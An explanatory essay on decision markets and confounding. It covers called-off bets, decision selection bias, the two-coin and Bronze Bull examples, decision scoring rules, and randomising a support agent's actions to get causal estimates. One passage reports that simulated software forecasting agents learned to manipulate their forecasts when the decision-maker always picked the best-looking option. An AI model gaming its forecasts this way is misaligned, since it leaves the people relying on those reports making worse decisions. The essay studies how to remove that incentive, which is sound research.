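Called-off bets are one way to get a conditional estimate. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson calculates one from the prices of two simpler contracts. If "$1 if troops move and there is war" trades at $0.06 and "$1 if troops move" trades at $0.20, the estimated chance of war given a troop movement is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

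An observer can also try to infer conditional prices from how ordinary prices move together. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) used this method to estimate that US Senate candidate Graham Platner staying in the race reduced the Democrats' chance of winning by about ten percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. If news raises the chance that Platner withdraws by 20 points and the chance of a Democratic win by two, and changes nothing else, then a win must be ten points more likely without him. The post acknowledges assuming that the news did not also change the party's prospects directly, which a scandal could easily do. Trading the conditional contracts themselves would make the inference unnecessary, but their prices would still reflect the chance of winning in cases where Platner withdrew, and a candidate's reasons for withdrawing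 may also affect voters.

In the support-ticket example, such prices can be far from the causal expectation. Suppose that people who cannot read the customers' messages bet on whether each ticket will be resolved, while the agent keeps choosing as before. Contracts on escalation break even at $0.45 and contracts on answering at $0.75, which are the raw averages in the records. Traders cannot profit by correcting these prices, even though escalation makes both kinds of ticket more likely to be resolved.

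### An election with no effect

The blogger Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gives an example in which everyone knows that the decision makes no difference and the market still favours one side. American voters must choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and they want to know which choice makes a North Korean nuclear attack less likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. In four of them Kim Jong-un stays in power, and in three a rebellion overthrows him. The states fall out like this:

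| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Kim stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| Kim is overthrown | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| All states | 3 states, attack in 1 | 4 states, attack in 1 |

In each state, the attack either happens or doesn't, whoever wins. If Clinton were made the winner in all seven states, there would be an attack in two of them, and the same is true of Bush, so the causal probability of an attack is 2/7 under either candidate. But the contract "Clinton wins and there is an attack" is worth 1/7 of its payout, and Clinton wins in 3/7 of cases, so the market's estimate of the probability of an attack given a Clinton win is 1/3. For Bush it is 1/4. Voters who follow the market will therefore elect Bush, even though electing him doesn't make an attack less likely.

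Kim's survival is the confounder, since it is correlated with both a Clinton victory and an attack. The adjustment formula removes the difference between the candidates. For either one, the chance of attack is 1/2 if Kim survives and zero if he doesn't. Kim survives with probability 4/7, so the adjusted chance of attack is 1/2 × 4/7 = 2/7 for both. All the traders in the example have seen the table, and none has secret information. They price the contracts at 1/3 and 1/4 because the contracts break even at those prices.

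Anders_H considers two remedies. One is to run separate markets for each value of the confounder and combine their prices by the adjustment formula. With ten yes-or-no confounders, that would take 2,048 markets, and the organiser would have to refund the bets in almost all of them. A commenter replied that far fewer are needed when most of the variables don't influence each other. Traders might also disagree about what the confounders are. The other is for the voters to commit, before trading starts, to letting the prices alone choose the president. Kim's fate could then affect the election only through the prices.

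Another commenter asked when people learn whether Kim has fallen. If they know before they trade, both prices will be 1/2 or both will be zero. Anders_H agreed that the problem arises when traders set a price before the confounding event and the decision comes after it.

### Decision selection bias

Hanson had known about the problem for years and named it decision selection bias. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates it with a board that must keep or fire its chief executive. The share price would take one value if the executive stayed and another if the executive left. Speculators know only that this pair of values lies somewhere in an oval on a graph, with every point equally likely. The board knows the exact point and chooses accordingly.

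Speculators therefore price the "sacked" contract by averaging over the part of the oval where sacking is better, and the "kept" contract by averaging over the part where keeping is better. Hanson drew the oval so that sacking is better on average over the whole oval, but the two prices make keeping look better.

A simpler version has only two possibilities. Suppose the shares will be worth $100 if the executive goes. If the executive stays, they will be worth either $60 or $130 with equal chance, which is $95 on average. A board that knows which it is will keep the executive only in the $130 case, so the contracts trade at $130 for keeping and $100 for sacking. Given what the speculators know, sacking is better by $5, yet the contract for keeping trades $30 higher. This doesn't harm the board, which already knew the answer, but it could mislead someone who lacks the board's knowledge and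 takes the prices at face value, such as a shareholder voting on the matter.

Hanson calls this a worst case and plots ovals with other correlations to argue that the bias is rare overall. Many of these shapes produce no reversal, but the plots can't show how often real decisions have the shapes that do, which one would need to know to judge how rare the bias is.

Hanson points out that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision reflects information that the prices do not. Traders who could read the support tickets would price a hard ticket at $0.40 if escalated and $0.30 if answered, which is the right comparison. He therefore recommends letting the decision-makers trade in the market, or having the prices determine the decision. The time of the decision should also be clear in advance, so that traders don't worry that someone will learn more before then.

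Letting the prices decide would work for the tickets even if no trader could read them. The agent's judgement would no longer affect which tickets went to a specialist, so each contract would cover the normal mix of easy and hard ones. The contracts would break even at $0.65 for escalating and $0.55 for answering. The organisation would pay for this by throwing away what the agent knows about each ticket. (Hanson also suggests making some decisions at random.)

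### The 60% coin and the trick coin

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that letting market prices determine the decision does not solve the problem. In the example, there are two coins, each with its own market. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds the bets on the other coin. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands the same way every time, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.

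Coin A is the better one to flip. But a trader can expect that before the market closes somebody may find out what coin B is. If it is all heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If it is all tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. Let c be the chance of cancellation if coin B is all tails, and assume that an all-heads coin always gets flipped. A trader who pays x for a contract on coin B makes

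0.59 × (1 − x) − 0.41 × (1 − c) × x

on average, and breaks even at

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

If there is no chance of discovery, c is zero and the price is $0.59, which is correct. Once c exceeds about 4%, the price passes $0.60 and the worse coin is priced higher than the better one. If discovery is certain, the price is $1.

The bias can cause large errors. When c = 0.5, any trick coin with more than a 43% chance of being all heads will trade above $0.60. If the market closes before anyone finds out whether the coin is all heads, the organiser may flip a coin that is up to 17 percentage points less likely to land heads than the alternative.

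Changing the payouts doesn't help, and Dynomight has a short proof of this. Suppose the payout can depend in any way on the price the trader paid, the closing price and the outcome, as long as the organiser refunds the bet when the closing price falls below some threshold. Suppose also that two traders agree on the chance that the bet will go ahead and on everything that would happen if it did. They disagree only about how the coin would have landed in the cases where the organiser doesn't flip it. Since they get their money back in those cases, both expect the same profit from any bet under any payout rule, so they will bid the same despite their different beliefs about the coin.

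For instance, both might put the chance of a flip at one half and the chance of heads after a flip at 90%. One thinks that the coin would land heads 10% of the time in the other cases, and the other thinks 50%. Their overall estimates are 50% and 70%, and no bid can reveal which is which. (The first version of the proof required agreement only on the average outcome after a flip. A reader pointed out that some payout rules depend on more than the average, and Dynomight strengthened the assumption.)

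The theorem applies to a single market. One commenter objected that a futarchy has a market for each option and only has to rank them correctly, which doesn't require anyone to bid their true beliefs. The objection is right about the proof, so the two-coin example matters more than the theorem, because it shows that the ranking can also be wrong.

### A market on the two coins

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, set up a real version of the coin market. Under the rules, Bailey would reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before trading closed. Traders soon bid coin B up to $0.90, although everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, reports that another user added derivative markets to try to close the gap, but it remained.

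In the formula, a price of $0.90 implies that c is 84%. Hanson later also allowed for the opposite mistake, in which an all-heads coin fails to win. If both mistakes are equally likely, a price of $0.90 implies that each happens about 14% of the time, so the answer hardly changes. It is a little odd that the figure isn't closer to 100%, since the rules promised traders a full day to react to the news. Perhaps they doubted that others would pay attention, or didn't want to tie up their play money for a few cents of profit.

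The result confirms little beyond Dynomight's prediction about prices before the news. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices matched the causal estimates by the time the market closed. The theory predicts this whichever kind of coin Bailey revealed. If coin B was all heads, a high price was correct, and if it was all tails, traders had a day to sell it before the organiser chose. The market could have misled only people who acted on its prices more than a day before it closed.

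The newsletter article accepts the result but argues that the set-up is too artificial to show much about decision markets in general. The set-up requires exact odds that everybody knows, a truth that is revealed on schedule before the market closes, and a decision that follows mechanically from the prices. Exact odds aren't essential, since the break-even calculation works just as well with rough ones, but the scheduled revelation matters a great deal.

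The article also describes a rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose each move and beat a single opponent 4–3. A player who moved at random would win such a match half the time, so the win is very little evidence for futarchy.

### When the information arrives

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that conditional prices in the coin market are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. But he argues that the bias arises only when traders set the price, new information then comes out, and somebody uses that information to decide. An organiser can avoid the problem by reading the prices when no more news can arrive before the decision. In Bailey's market, that means ignoring any price from before the last day.

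Dynomight had anticipated this with a variant in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes, on a 2 the organiser reveals coin B's nature, and on any other number nothing happens. The revelation and the close are equally likely to come first, so c is 0.5 and coin B trades at about $0.74. It stays at that price until a 1 or a 2 comes up, so if the market closes first, the last price before the decision is wrong.

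Hanson accepts this too, and proposes splitting the decision up. Just before each possible closing time, a market would offer three options: flip coin A, flip coin B, or wait. Traders who think the truth about coin B may soon come out can bet on waiting, so a contract on flipping coin B today no longer gains value from anything that might happen tomorrow. This seems to solve the variant, but the organiser has to know in advance when information might arrive and run new markets each time, which is harder for decisions about chief executives than for the coin example.

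Commenters on Dynomight's post replied differently, arguing that the inflated price makes sense only for a trader who expects others to find out the truth and settle the outcome. Suppose a coin will be flipped only if its price ends above $0.50. Five minutes before the close, a trader who believes the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads accidentally bids the price up from $0.40 to $0.51. The trader would be wrong to infer from the new price that somebody has discovered the coin is a good one, because the trader's own bid raised it. The trader should sell. More generally, nobody should push an option into first place unless they think it is worth the price if it goes ahead.

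On this view, the prices of losing options are unreliable, but the winner may still be the right one. One commenter imagined a market on cancer treatments in which one option is amputating the left leg. Scans have a 1% chance of showing that this is the best treatment. Contracts on amputation are a cheap gamble, because traders will almost certainly get a refund and will be paid well if amputation is chosen. The price can rise far above what amputation is worth for a typical patient, but only while amputation remains unlikely to win.

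This argument is sound when no new information can arrive after the bid, but it fails in the variant with the random close. A trader whose own bid pushes coin B into first place at $0.65 still expects a profit there, because there is an even chance that the truth will be revealed before the decision, bringing a refund if the coin is bad. A price for coin B below coin A's would not be stable either. The contract on coin B would then take effect only if the coin had been shown to be all heads, so anyone could buy it without risk. The commenters' reply therefore depends on Hanson's condition. Dynomight accepts that traders who know their bid is the last should bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last moment to trade, which would prevent the market from combining what they know.

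### The Bronze Bull

In the coin example, someone outside the market reveals the truth. An argument from January 2026 tries to show that a market can create confounding without outside news, even when its prices alone determine the decision. In its example, someone proposes building a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slightly more harm than good. But if traders believe that the market would approve such a waste only when the economy was strong, they will treat approval as a sign of good times. Contracts on approval will then trade higher than contracts on rejection, and the market will approve the bull.

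The argument comes with a small model. The economy is good with probability p, and welfare is then higher than in bad times by some gap. The market approves the bull with probability a in good times and 1 − a in bad times. If the statue changes welfare by the same amount τ in both, the difference between the two conditional expectations is

gap × [P(good | approved) − P(good | rejected)] + τ

The causal difference is τ alone. Take p = 0.5, a = 0.9, a gap of 0.5 and τ = −0.05. By Bayes' rule, the chance of good times is 0.9 after approval and 0.1 after rejection, so the conditional difference is

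0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 0.05 = +0.35

The bull does harm but has a large lead, and with these numbers any value of a above 0.55 is enough to get it approved. A useful bailout has the opposite problem. If it raises welfare by 0.05 but markets approve it in 10% of good times and 90% of bad times, the difference is −0.35 and the market rejects it. The effect fades when everyone already knows how the economy is doing. At p = 0.99, traders learn almost nothing from approval, and the bull's difference falls to about −0.01.

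The arithmetic is right, but the 0.9 needs defending, because the model assumes that approval goes with good times and does not derive this from how people trade. The proposed explanation is that the traders' belief is a superstition that comes true because everybody shares it. It supposedly lasts because it is convenient. A trader with private bad news about the economy would normally have to bet in both markets and have half the money tied up for nothing, but can use the shared belief to predict which market will count.

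Hanson's condition gives a way to check this. Suppose welfare is 0.75 in good times and 0.25 in bad, the contracts trade at 0.65 for approval and 0.30 for rejection, and the market is about to close. If no trader knows anything about the economy, approval is practically certain and gives no information about whether times are good. The approval contract is then worth only 0.45, so traders will sell it at 0.65, which ends the superstition.

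Suppose instead that the price is high because informed traders have good news. Then 0.65 is a fair price for approval, but rejection would be worth 0.70, since the good times would come either way and there would be no statue to pay for. The rejection price of 0.30 is therefore too low. To correct it, somebody would have to bid it up past 0.65, and would gain at most 0.05 on each contract bought above that price. A trader who had already bought approval cheaply would lose that profit if the bull were rejected, because the organiser would refund the bet. So the mistake could last, particularly in a market with few traders.

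The Bronze Bull is therefore a real possibility, though the argument calls it the default and doesn't show that. It needs private information about the economy, a shared belief about what approval means, and nobody with both the money and the motive to correct the losing price. It does show that putting the prices in charge is not a complete defence. Hanson's condition concerns what the prices reflect, and the price of an option that everyone expects to lose may reflect very little. (Proposals to settle some bets at random have critics of their own, who object that wealthy bidders could then buy the decision.)

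### Ford's feature markets

Evidence for the same argument comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Ford employees bet on whether new car features would reach a set level of interest in a focus group, and each contract paid out if its feature did. Prices below about 0.7 were much too high, and features with mixed support among employees never reached the required level.

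The critic's explanation is decision selection bias. An employee who thinks an in-car vacuum cleaner is a stupid idea may still reason that, if management shows it to customers, it must have some merit. The employee would then value the contract more highly than they would based on their own opinion of the vacuum alone.

For this to be right, Ford must have shown customers only some of the features, but the two versions of the study conflict on whether it did. The 2013 draft says that Ford eventually showed every feature and never cancelled a trade. The published version says that Ford later reported that the markets included features it did not show to customers, and that it may have refunded bets on them, although the data recorded those bets as worth zero.

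If the draft is correct, there was no selection and something else caused the high prices. Cowgill and Zitzewitz checked whether prices had stayed near their starting value of 0.5 because few people traded. They found much the same pattern after the first 25, 50 or 100 trades in a feature. Optimism about the company's ideas could explain the prices, but at Ford an optimistic bet always meant buying, so the data can't separate optimism from a preference for buying.

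If the published version is correct, some of the overpricing may not exist. A contract that Ford refunded should not count as a failure, and counting it as one makes any price above zero look too high. Traders might have priced the features shown to customers quite accurately. That would be compatible with selection, since the theory predicts accurate conditional prices, but it would be evidence for selection only if Ford chose which features to show using information that the traders lacked. The data also cover only 15 days, after which Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid according to the final market price. The abstract of Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, mentions an optimism bias only at Google, whereas the draft's abstract mentioned one at both Google and Ford. On balance, the Ford markets do little to settle the dispute.

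Decision markets show how acting on a forecast can prevent people from getting evidence that it was wrong. InternetNews' *Ford Taps Cloud Based Prediction Market* reports that Ford stopped early work on the vacuum after the market showed little interest in it, and also dropped a Ford bicycle carrier. Focus groups might still have reported on those features, but without sales, Ford could not learn from buyers whether dropping them was a mistake.

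Ford's other markets, on weekly car sales, had a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the company's expert forecasters, though with only 13 weeks of data the difference could be chance. Nobody used the prices in those markets to choose between actions, so traders only had to predict what would happen.

### An agent that acts on its own forecasts

The central result about called-off bets holds for a learned predictor, without any traders. Suppose that a developer trains a model to predict the outcome of each action and can score its prediction q only when the agent takes that action. With the usual squared error, the average loss from action A is

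P(A) × E[(Y − q)² | A]

and the q that minimises it is E[Y | A], the same number as the break-even price. If the predictor also sees features of the situation, it learns the conditional expectation given those features. Dynomight's theorem carries over for the same reason. Two accounts of the world that agree about every case in which the agent acted, and about how often it acts, give the same loss under any scoring rule. Training therefore can't choose between them, even if they disagree completely about what the action would have done elsewhere.

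Under Hanson's condition, the predictor should have everything that influenced the choice of action. If a program calculates an escalation score before the agent reads the message, the agent gets new information between the forecast and the decision, which is the sequence Hanson warns against. Calculating the score afterwards, from the same message the agent read, removes this source of bias.

A check that comes after the agent's choice can also bias the estimate of that choice's value. Suppose the support agent drafts answers and a human reviewer stops bad drafts before customers see them. If 59% of the drafts are sound and the reviewer catches 84% of the rest, then 90% of the answers that customers receive will be sound. These numbers are the same as in the coin market. A predictor trained only on answers that went out will estimate the value of drafting an answer at 0.90, but if a manager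 relied on that figure to dismiss the reviewer, the success rate would be 0.59.

If the predictor has all the relevant information and the agent always takes the action with the best forecast, the new records will be free of confounding. They will still contain no results for the actions the agent rejects, so an error that makes an action look worse than the alternatives can last indefinitely. Suppose that escalating a hard ticket works 40% of the time and answering one works 30% of the time. If the predictor correctly estimates 0.30 for answering but starts at 0.25 for escalating, the agent will answer every hard ticket and the 0.25 will never change. If the estimate for escalating instead started too high, at 0.55, the agent would escalate, and the results would bring the estimate down toward 0.40.

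In a market, a trader who thought escalation was worth $0.40 could profit from the low estimate by buying contracts at $0.25, pushing the price past $0.30, and collecting when the escalations went ahead. The Bronze Bull shows that this incentive can be too weak to work, but a predictor inside an agent doesn't have it at all, because it isn't rewarded for being right about an action the agent doesn't take.

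The lack of incentives also removes some of the problems that worry critics of futarchy. A predictor trained only for accuracy has no money to tie up. It gains nothing by waiting until the last moment, by bidding high on coin B so that others might discover the truth, or by adopting a superstition that makes its capital go further. If its estimates are inflated, the cause is the selection of cases in its training data, which a developer can examine directly.

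The two settings also differ in how often the choice comes up. A country elects one president at a time, and a board can't both keep and sack the same executive to see which works better. Anders_H gave this as a reason experiments rarely help with the questions futarchy is meant to answer. A support agent handles thousands of similar tickets, so it can send a specialist a few of the hard ones it would otherwise have answered itself, with little loss.

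## Randomising actions and recording their probabilities

A confounder misleads because it influences which action the agent takes. Choosing the action at random prevents anything about the ticket from influencing it. Suppose the developer flips a coin for each of the 1,000 support tickets, and the agent escalates on heads. About half of the escalated tickets and half of the answered ones will then be hard. In the formulas of the first section, P(z | a) equals P(z), so the conditional and causal expectations are the same. The raw averages are about 65% for escalating and 55% for answering. Randomising also prevents confounding by variables the developer hasn't considered, such as the customer's temper, because they can't affect the coin either.

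### Why the probability has to be on record

A fair coin ignores what the agent knows about each ticket, so the developer might prefer odds that depend on the ticket, say a 90% chance of escalation for hard tickets and 10% for easy ones, and use a random number generator to make each choice. Among tickets of the same kind, the choice is then random. But randomising is not enough by itself when the odds vary. The raw averages would still be the misleading 45% and 75%, because hard tickets would still make up 90% of the escalations.

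The developer can correct for this by saving the probability of each action when the agent takes it, and then dividing each result by that probability. Among escalated tickets, the 45 easy ones that the specialists resolved count as 45/0.1 = 450, and the 180 hard ones as 180/0.9 = 200. That makes 650 in every 1,000. For answered tickets the sum is 360/0.9 + 15/0.1 = 550. These are the causal expectations, and the developer got them without knowing which tickets were hard. (The same division is the starting point for reusing old records.)

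Each recorded probability has to be the actual chance that the agent would take that action in that case. If an agent escalates 90% of hard tickets by a fixed rule, its propensity to escalate is 1 for some of them and 0 for the others, and whatever separates the two groups may also affect the result. A recorded probability of 0.9 is valid only if each hard ticket had a 90% chance of being escalated.

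### Paying forecasters for every action

When forecasts guide a choice, a forecaster may also want to steer it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks likelier to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert believes that solar's chance is really 1/3 and that the figure for wind is right. The company pays for improvements to the forecast, measured by the quadratic score

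s = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes)

which rewards honesty in an ordinary prediction market. If the expert is honest here, the company picks wind, never learns how solar would have done, and pays nothing for the correction. If the expert claims that wind has no chance at all, the company picks solar and the expert earns 2/9 on average. The lie about wind is free because nobody will see it fail.

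Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, remove this incentive with a decision scoring rule. The decision-maker reads the final forecasts and draws an action at random, giving each action k a probability q_k above zero. If the draw picks k, the forecaster gets the ordinary score divided by q_k. With p_k for the forecast about action k, the expected payment is

Σ_k q_k × E[s(p_k, Y) | do(k)] / q_k = Σ_k E[s(p_k, Y) | do(k)]

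The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster's expected payment doesn't depend on them. It equals what they would expect if the company took every action and scored every forecast. If the company gives its favourite a 90% chance and the other option 10%, the honest expert now earns 2/9 on average, because the company tries solar a tenth of the time and pays ten times as much for the correction when it does. The liar earns the same 2/9 on solar but loses 8/25 on wind, for an average loss of about 0.10.

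The company can therefore rely heavily on the forecasts, but it can't pick the best-looking action every time. If two experts disagree only about an action that the company will certainly not take, they expect the same results from every action it might take, so any given report earns both of them the same expected payment. No payment rule can then make honesty the single best report for each of them. Dynomight's theorem about refunded bets uses much the same idea.

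Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If students can guess which question it will be, they will neglect the others. If any question might be chosen, and the assistant weights the mark by the inverse of that question's probability of being chosen, students do best to work on all of them. The forecasters don't need to know the probabilities in advance, only that no action has a probability of zero.

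This rule can lead to very large payments, because an action with a 1-in-1,000 chance has its score multiplied by 1,000. The worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The decision-maker can use a budget to set a minimum probability for each action. If the largest ordinary score for an action is $10 and the budget is $200, the action needs a probability of at least 5%, and the remaining probability can go to the favourite. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turn the rule into tradable contracts. A contract on escalation with q = 0.05 would pay $20 if the agent escalates and the ticket is resolved, and nothing otherwise, with no refunds. If the chance of resolution after escalation is 65%, the contract's fair price is 0.05 × 0.65 × $20 = $0.65. Traders expect the same profit as under the scoring rule, though individual payouts differ,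 and buyers can't lose more than they paid.

Making the promise believable is harder. A manager who uses the rule to hire a programmer must sometimes hire the one who looks slower, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". The developer of a software agent can make the promise more believable by writing the odds into the code. For managers, Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper also describes an alternative without randomness, in which the manager asks a single expert which action to take, always follows the advice, and pays the expert a share of the profit. However, the manager learns nothing about the rejected options, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to do this with several experts.

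The rule also works for forecasters that learn by trial and error. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated software agents that privately drew balls from two urns and took turns revising a forecast of each urn's type. A decision-maker then picked one urn. When it picked at random and divided the scores by the probabilities, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the group learned as efficiently as a single agent with all the information. When it always picked the urn that looked best, the agents began to manipulate the forecasts, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good.

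*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also proposes countering manipulation by making predictors compete, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Models trained this way did not learn to influence the outcome in a toy environment that rewarded predictors for doing so. Competition addresses the motive to manipulate, but it doesn't produce results for actions that nobody takes. The paper notes that choosing actions at random gives predictors a further incentive to be honest about actions that would otherwise not be taken.

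### Randomising only now and then

Most proposals for decision markets randomise the decision only rarely. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson recalls a 2006 proposal of his in which the organiser rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide whether to change the policy. A separate set of bets counts only in that case, which happens 1 time in 36. Dynomight describes nearly the same scheme with a 20-sided die. If the die shows a 20, the organiser decides by coin flip and the bets stand. Otherwise, the organiser refunds the bets and decides freely, with the prices as a guide. A science funder could take bets on a hundred proposed trials, run five at random, refund the bets on the others, and use the prices to choose ten more trials.

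In both schemes, a bet counts only if the choice it concerns was made at random, so its fair price is the causal expectation. How the organiser makes other choices does not affect that price.

Hanson's more recent suggestion is to reject at random 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to do much less harm than adopting bad proposals at random, and it gives better evidence about what happens without a change. He acknowledges that it leaves the estimates for adopted proposals open to bias. A reader asked whether the rejection bets would have to depend on the rejection being random. The Bronze Bull example, in which a market approves a harmful statue because approval signals good times, shows that they would. If one market covers all rejections, approval's lead over rejection falls only from +0.35 to +0.33. If the rejection bets count only after a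 random rejection, they cover the same mix of good and bad times as the approval bets. The rejection contract is then worth 0.70 and the approval contract 0.65, and the difference of −0.05 is the statue's true effect.

This works in only one direction. A useful bailout that the market wrongly rejects never enters the lottery, so nobody finds out that it would have helped. Which option counts as the change is also somewhat arbitrary, since rejecting a stimulus package is much the same as adopting austerity.

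Dynomight has another variant that uses the outcome of every decision. A moderator wants to read appeals from banned commenters only if the market gives them more than a 25% chance of success. The moderator reads all of those, plus one in ten of the rest, and bets on the appeals read from the rest are ten times as large. This again divides by the probability q that an appeal is read, which is 1 for the first group and 0.1 for the second.

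| Design | What is random | Which bets count | What the prices estimate |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Hanson's dice | 1 decision in 36 | Those on random decisions | Causal effect |
| Dynomight's die | 1 decision in 20 | Those on random decisions | Causal effect |
| Random rejection, one market | 5% of accepted proposals | All, at face value | Still mostly the conditional difference |
| Decision scoring rule | Every decision, at uneven odds | All, divided by the probability | Causal effect |

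### Two objections from 2026

The essay that introduced the Bronze Bull argues that randomisation can't fix decision markets. If a coin settles 5% of the decisions and all bets count, the part of the statue's lead that comes from signalling shrinks by 5%, from 0.40 to 0.38. Subtracting the harm of 0.05 leaves a lead of 0.33. A coin would have to settle seven in eight decisions to eliminate the lead.

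The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the probabilities of the actions. With a 5% lottery, the market's choice goes ahead 97.5% of the time and the other option 2.5% of the time. If the organiser divides each bet's profit or loss by the probability of the action taken, profits and losses in the rare cases are multiplied by 40, and good and bad times get equal weight under both options. The contracts are then worth 0.45 for approval and 0.50 for rejection, so the market rejects the statue. The essay also claims more broadly that no payment rule can both reward causal knowledge and let people act on it. Chen and colleagues' rule does both for forecasters who care only about their average payment from the market, provided that every action has some chance of being taken.

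The other objection is about forecasters who care about more than that. Suppose bets count only 1% of the time, when a coin awards a government contract to one of two firms. In the other 99% of cases, officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. The worse firm can bid up its own price, and it risks its stake L only in the 0.5% of cases where the coin picks it. If the contract is worth B, the firm's expected gain is

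0.99 × 0.8 × B − 0.005 × L

which stays positive until L reaches about 160 times B. Someone who knows better could bet against it, but might lock up $0.50 for a year to earn $0.10 with a probability of 0.5%. That is a return of 0.1%, well below what a government bond usually pays.

A stake of 160 times the contract is less absurd than it sounds, because the expected cost is 0.5% of the stake, or about 0.8 of the contract's value. The manipulation is worth that much to the firm, and a briber in an ordinary market would be willing to lose the same amount. The main difficulty is whether honest traders can find enough money to take the other side.

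Online commenters have suggested several ways to supply it. An organiser could run 1,000 markets and announce that all but one, chosen at random, will be cancelled. Traders could then use the same dollar as collateral in all of them, since they will need it only once. An organiser could also pay an insurer a little over $10,000 to cover a $10 million subsidy for traders that pays out one time in 1,000. Traders could also post lottery tickets as collateral. Each ticket would pay $1 only if the bets count, so it would cost about half a cent if the chance of that is 0.5%.

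These ideas would remove most of the cost of locked-up money, and I see no error in the arithmetic behind them.

But they would also make manipulation easier to finance, and few people will spend an hour studying a market that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying them.

A forecaster with a stake in the decision may lie even in a well-funded market. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains from predicting rain. The mayor can add a payment to cover what the forecaster loses by being honest, but has to know how much that is. With only a rough estimate, the mayor can limit the size of the lie but can't generally prevent it.

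None of this affects a predictor trained only for accuracy, which has neither money nor a stake in the decision.

### What it costs the support agent

The remaining drawback is the number of tickets the experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 55% and 65% (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 376 tickets per action, or 752 in all. If the developer randomises the action on only 5% of tickets, collecting those 752 takes about 15,000 tickets. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a one-point difference takes roughly 100 times as many, or 1.5 million tickets.

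The 752 coin flips themselves are cheap. A coin resolves 60% of tickets on average, which is no worse than the agent does now. Escalating everything would resolve 65%, so the coin-flipped tickets include about 38 failures that the best policy would have avoided. Meanwhile, the agent handles the other 14,300 tickets in the old way, and that costs about 710 more. If the developer had flipped a coin for every ticket, the experiment would have ended after 752 tickets. Randomising a small share looks cautious, but here most of the loss comes from waiting. (This ignores the specialists' time, and a small share makes more sense when one of the actions might do serious harm.)

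Recording the probability of each action can work better still. Suppose the agent keeps its present habits, but a random number generator makes each choice at 90% or 10% and the system saves the probability. Every ticket then adds to the evidence. If the developer compares the two actions among tickets with the same probabilities and averages the results, about 1,350 tickets are enough to detect the ten-point effect. The agent resolves as many tickets as before, so the experiment requires almost no extra work beyond the logging.

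### Actions too dangerous to try at random

Some actions should have a probability of zero. If a customer reports a smell of gas, no experiment justifies having the agent randomly suggest restarting the boiler. Dynomight recommends randomisation for conditional markets but hopes that NATO won't use it to decide on a no-fly zone over Ukraine. A tiny probability is a poor compromise, because even one such case in 1,000 may be unacceptable, and its result would get a weight of 1,000 and outweigh the rest of the data.

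The developer can still randomise among the safe actions, but will learn nothing about the excluded one. Hanson's one-sided lottery is useful when only one direction is risky. The agent could escalate every ticket it normally would, plus a random 5% of those it would otherwise answer. In the example, specialists would resolve 85% of those extra tickets, compared with 75% for the agent. The developer could safely conclude that the agent should escalate more, but would have no evidence on whether it could escalate less.

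Chance sometimes creates an experiment without deliberate randomisation. Hanson has proposed election markets in which bets count only if the vote is almost tied, since the winner is then nearly random. Dynomight points out that a near-tie can itself change what follows, for instance if a candidate who narrowly loses encourages riots. Similarly, a developer could compare tickets just above and just below a cut-off for escalation, though this covers only borderline cases.

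### When randomising discards information

Random assignment gives the right average effect, but the average may be a bad guide to the individual case. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), illustrate this with a dishonest casino. It has two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and each machine's lights blink half the time. These two facts together determine which machine a gambler is inclined to play, though the gamblers don't know it. The casino does, and its machines detect both conditions and pay less on the machine the gambler is drawn to. The chances of winning are:

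| | Plays machine 1 | Plays machine 2 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Inclined to play machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Inclined to play machine 2 | 45% | 15% |
| Machine assigned by coin | 30% | 30% |

The law requires a payout rate of 30%. Inspectors send random gamblers to random machines, measure exactly 30%, and approve the casino, but customers who choose their own machines win only 15% of the time. Bandit algorithms, the standard learning algorithms for repeated choices like this, do no better than choosing at random, because the machines pay equally well on average. But a gambler who always played the machine they were not inclined to choose would win 45% of the time.

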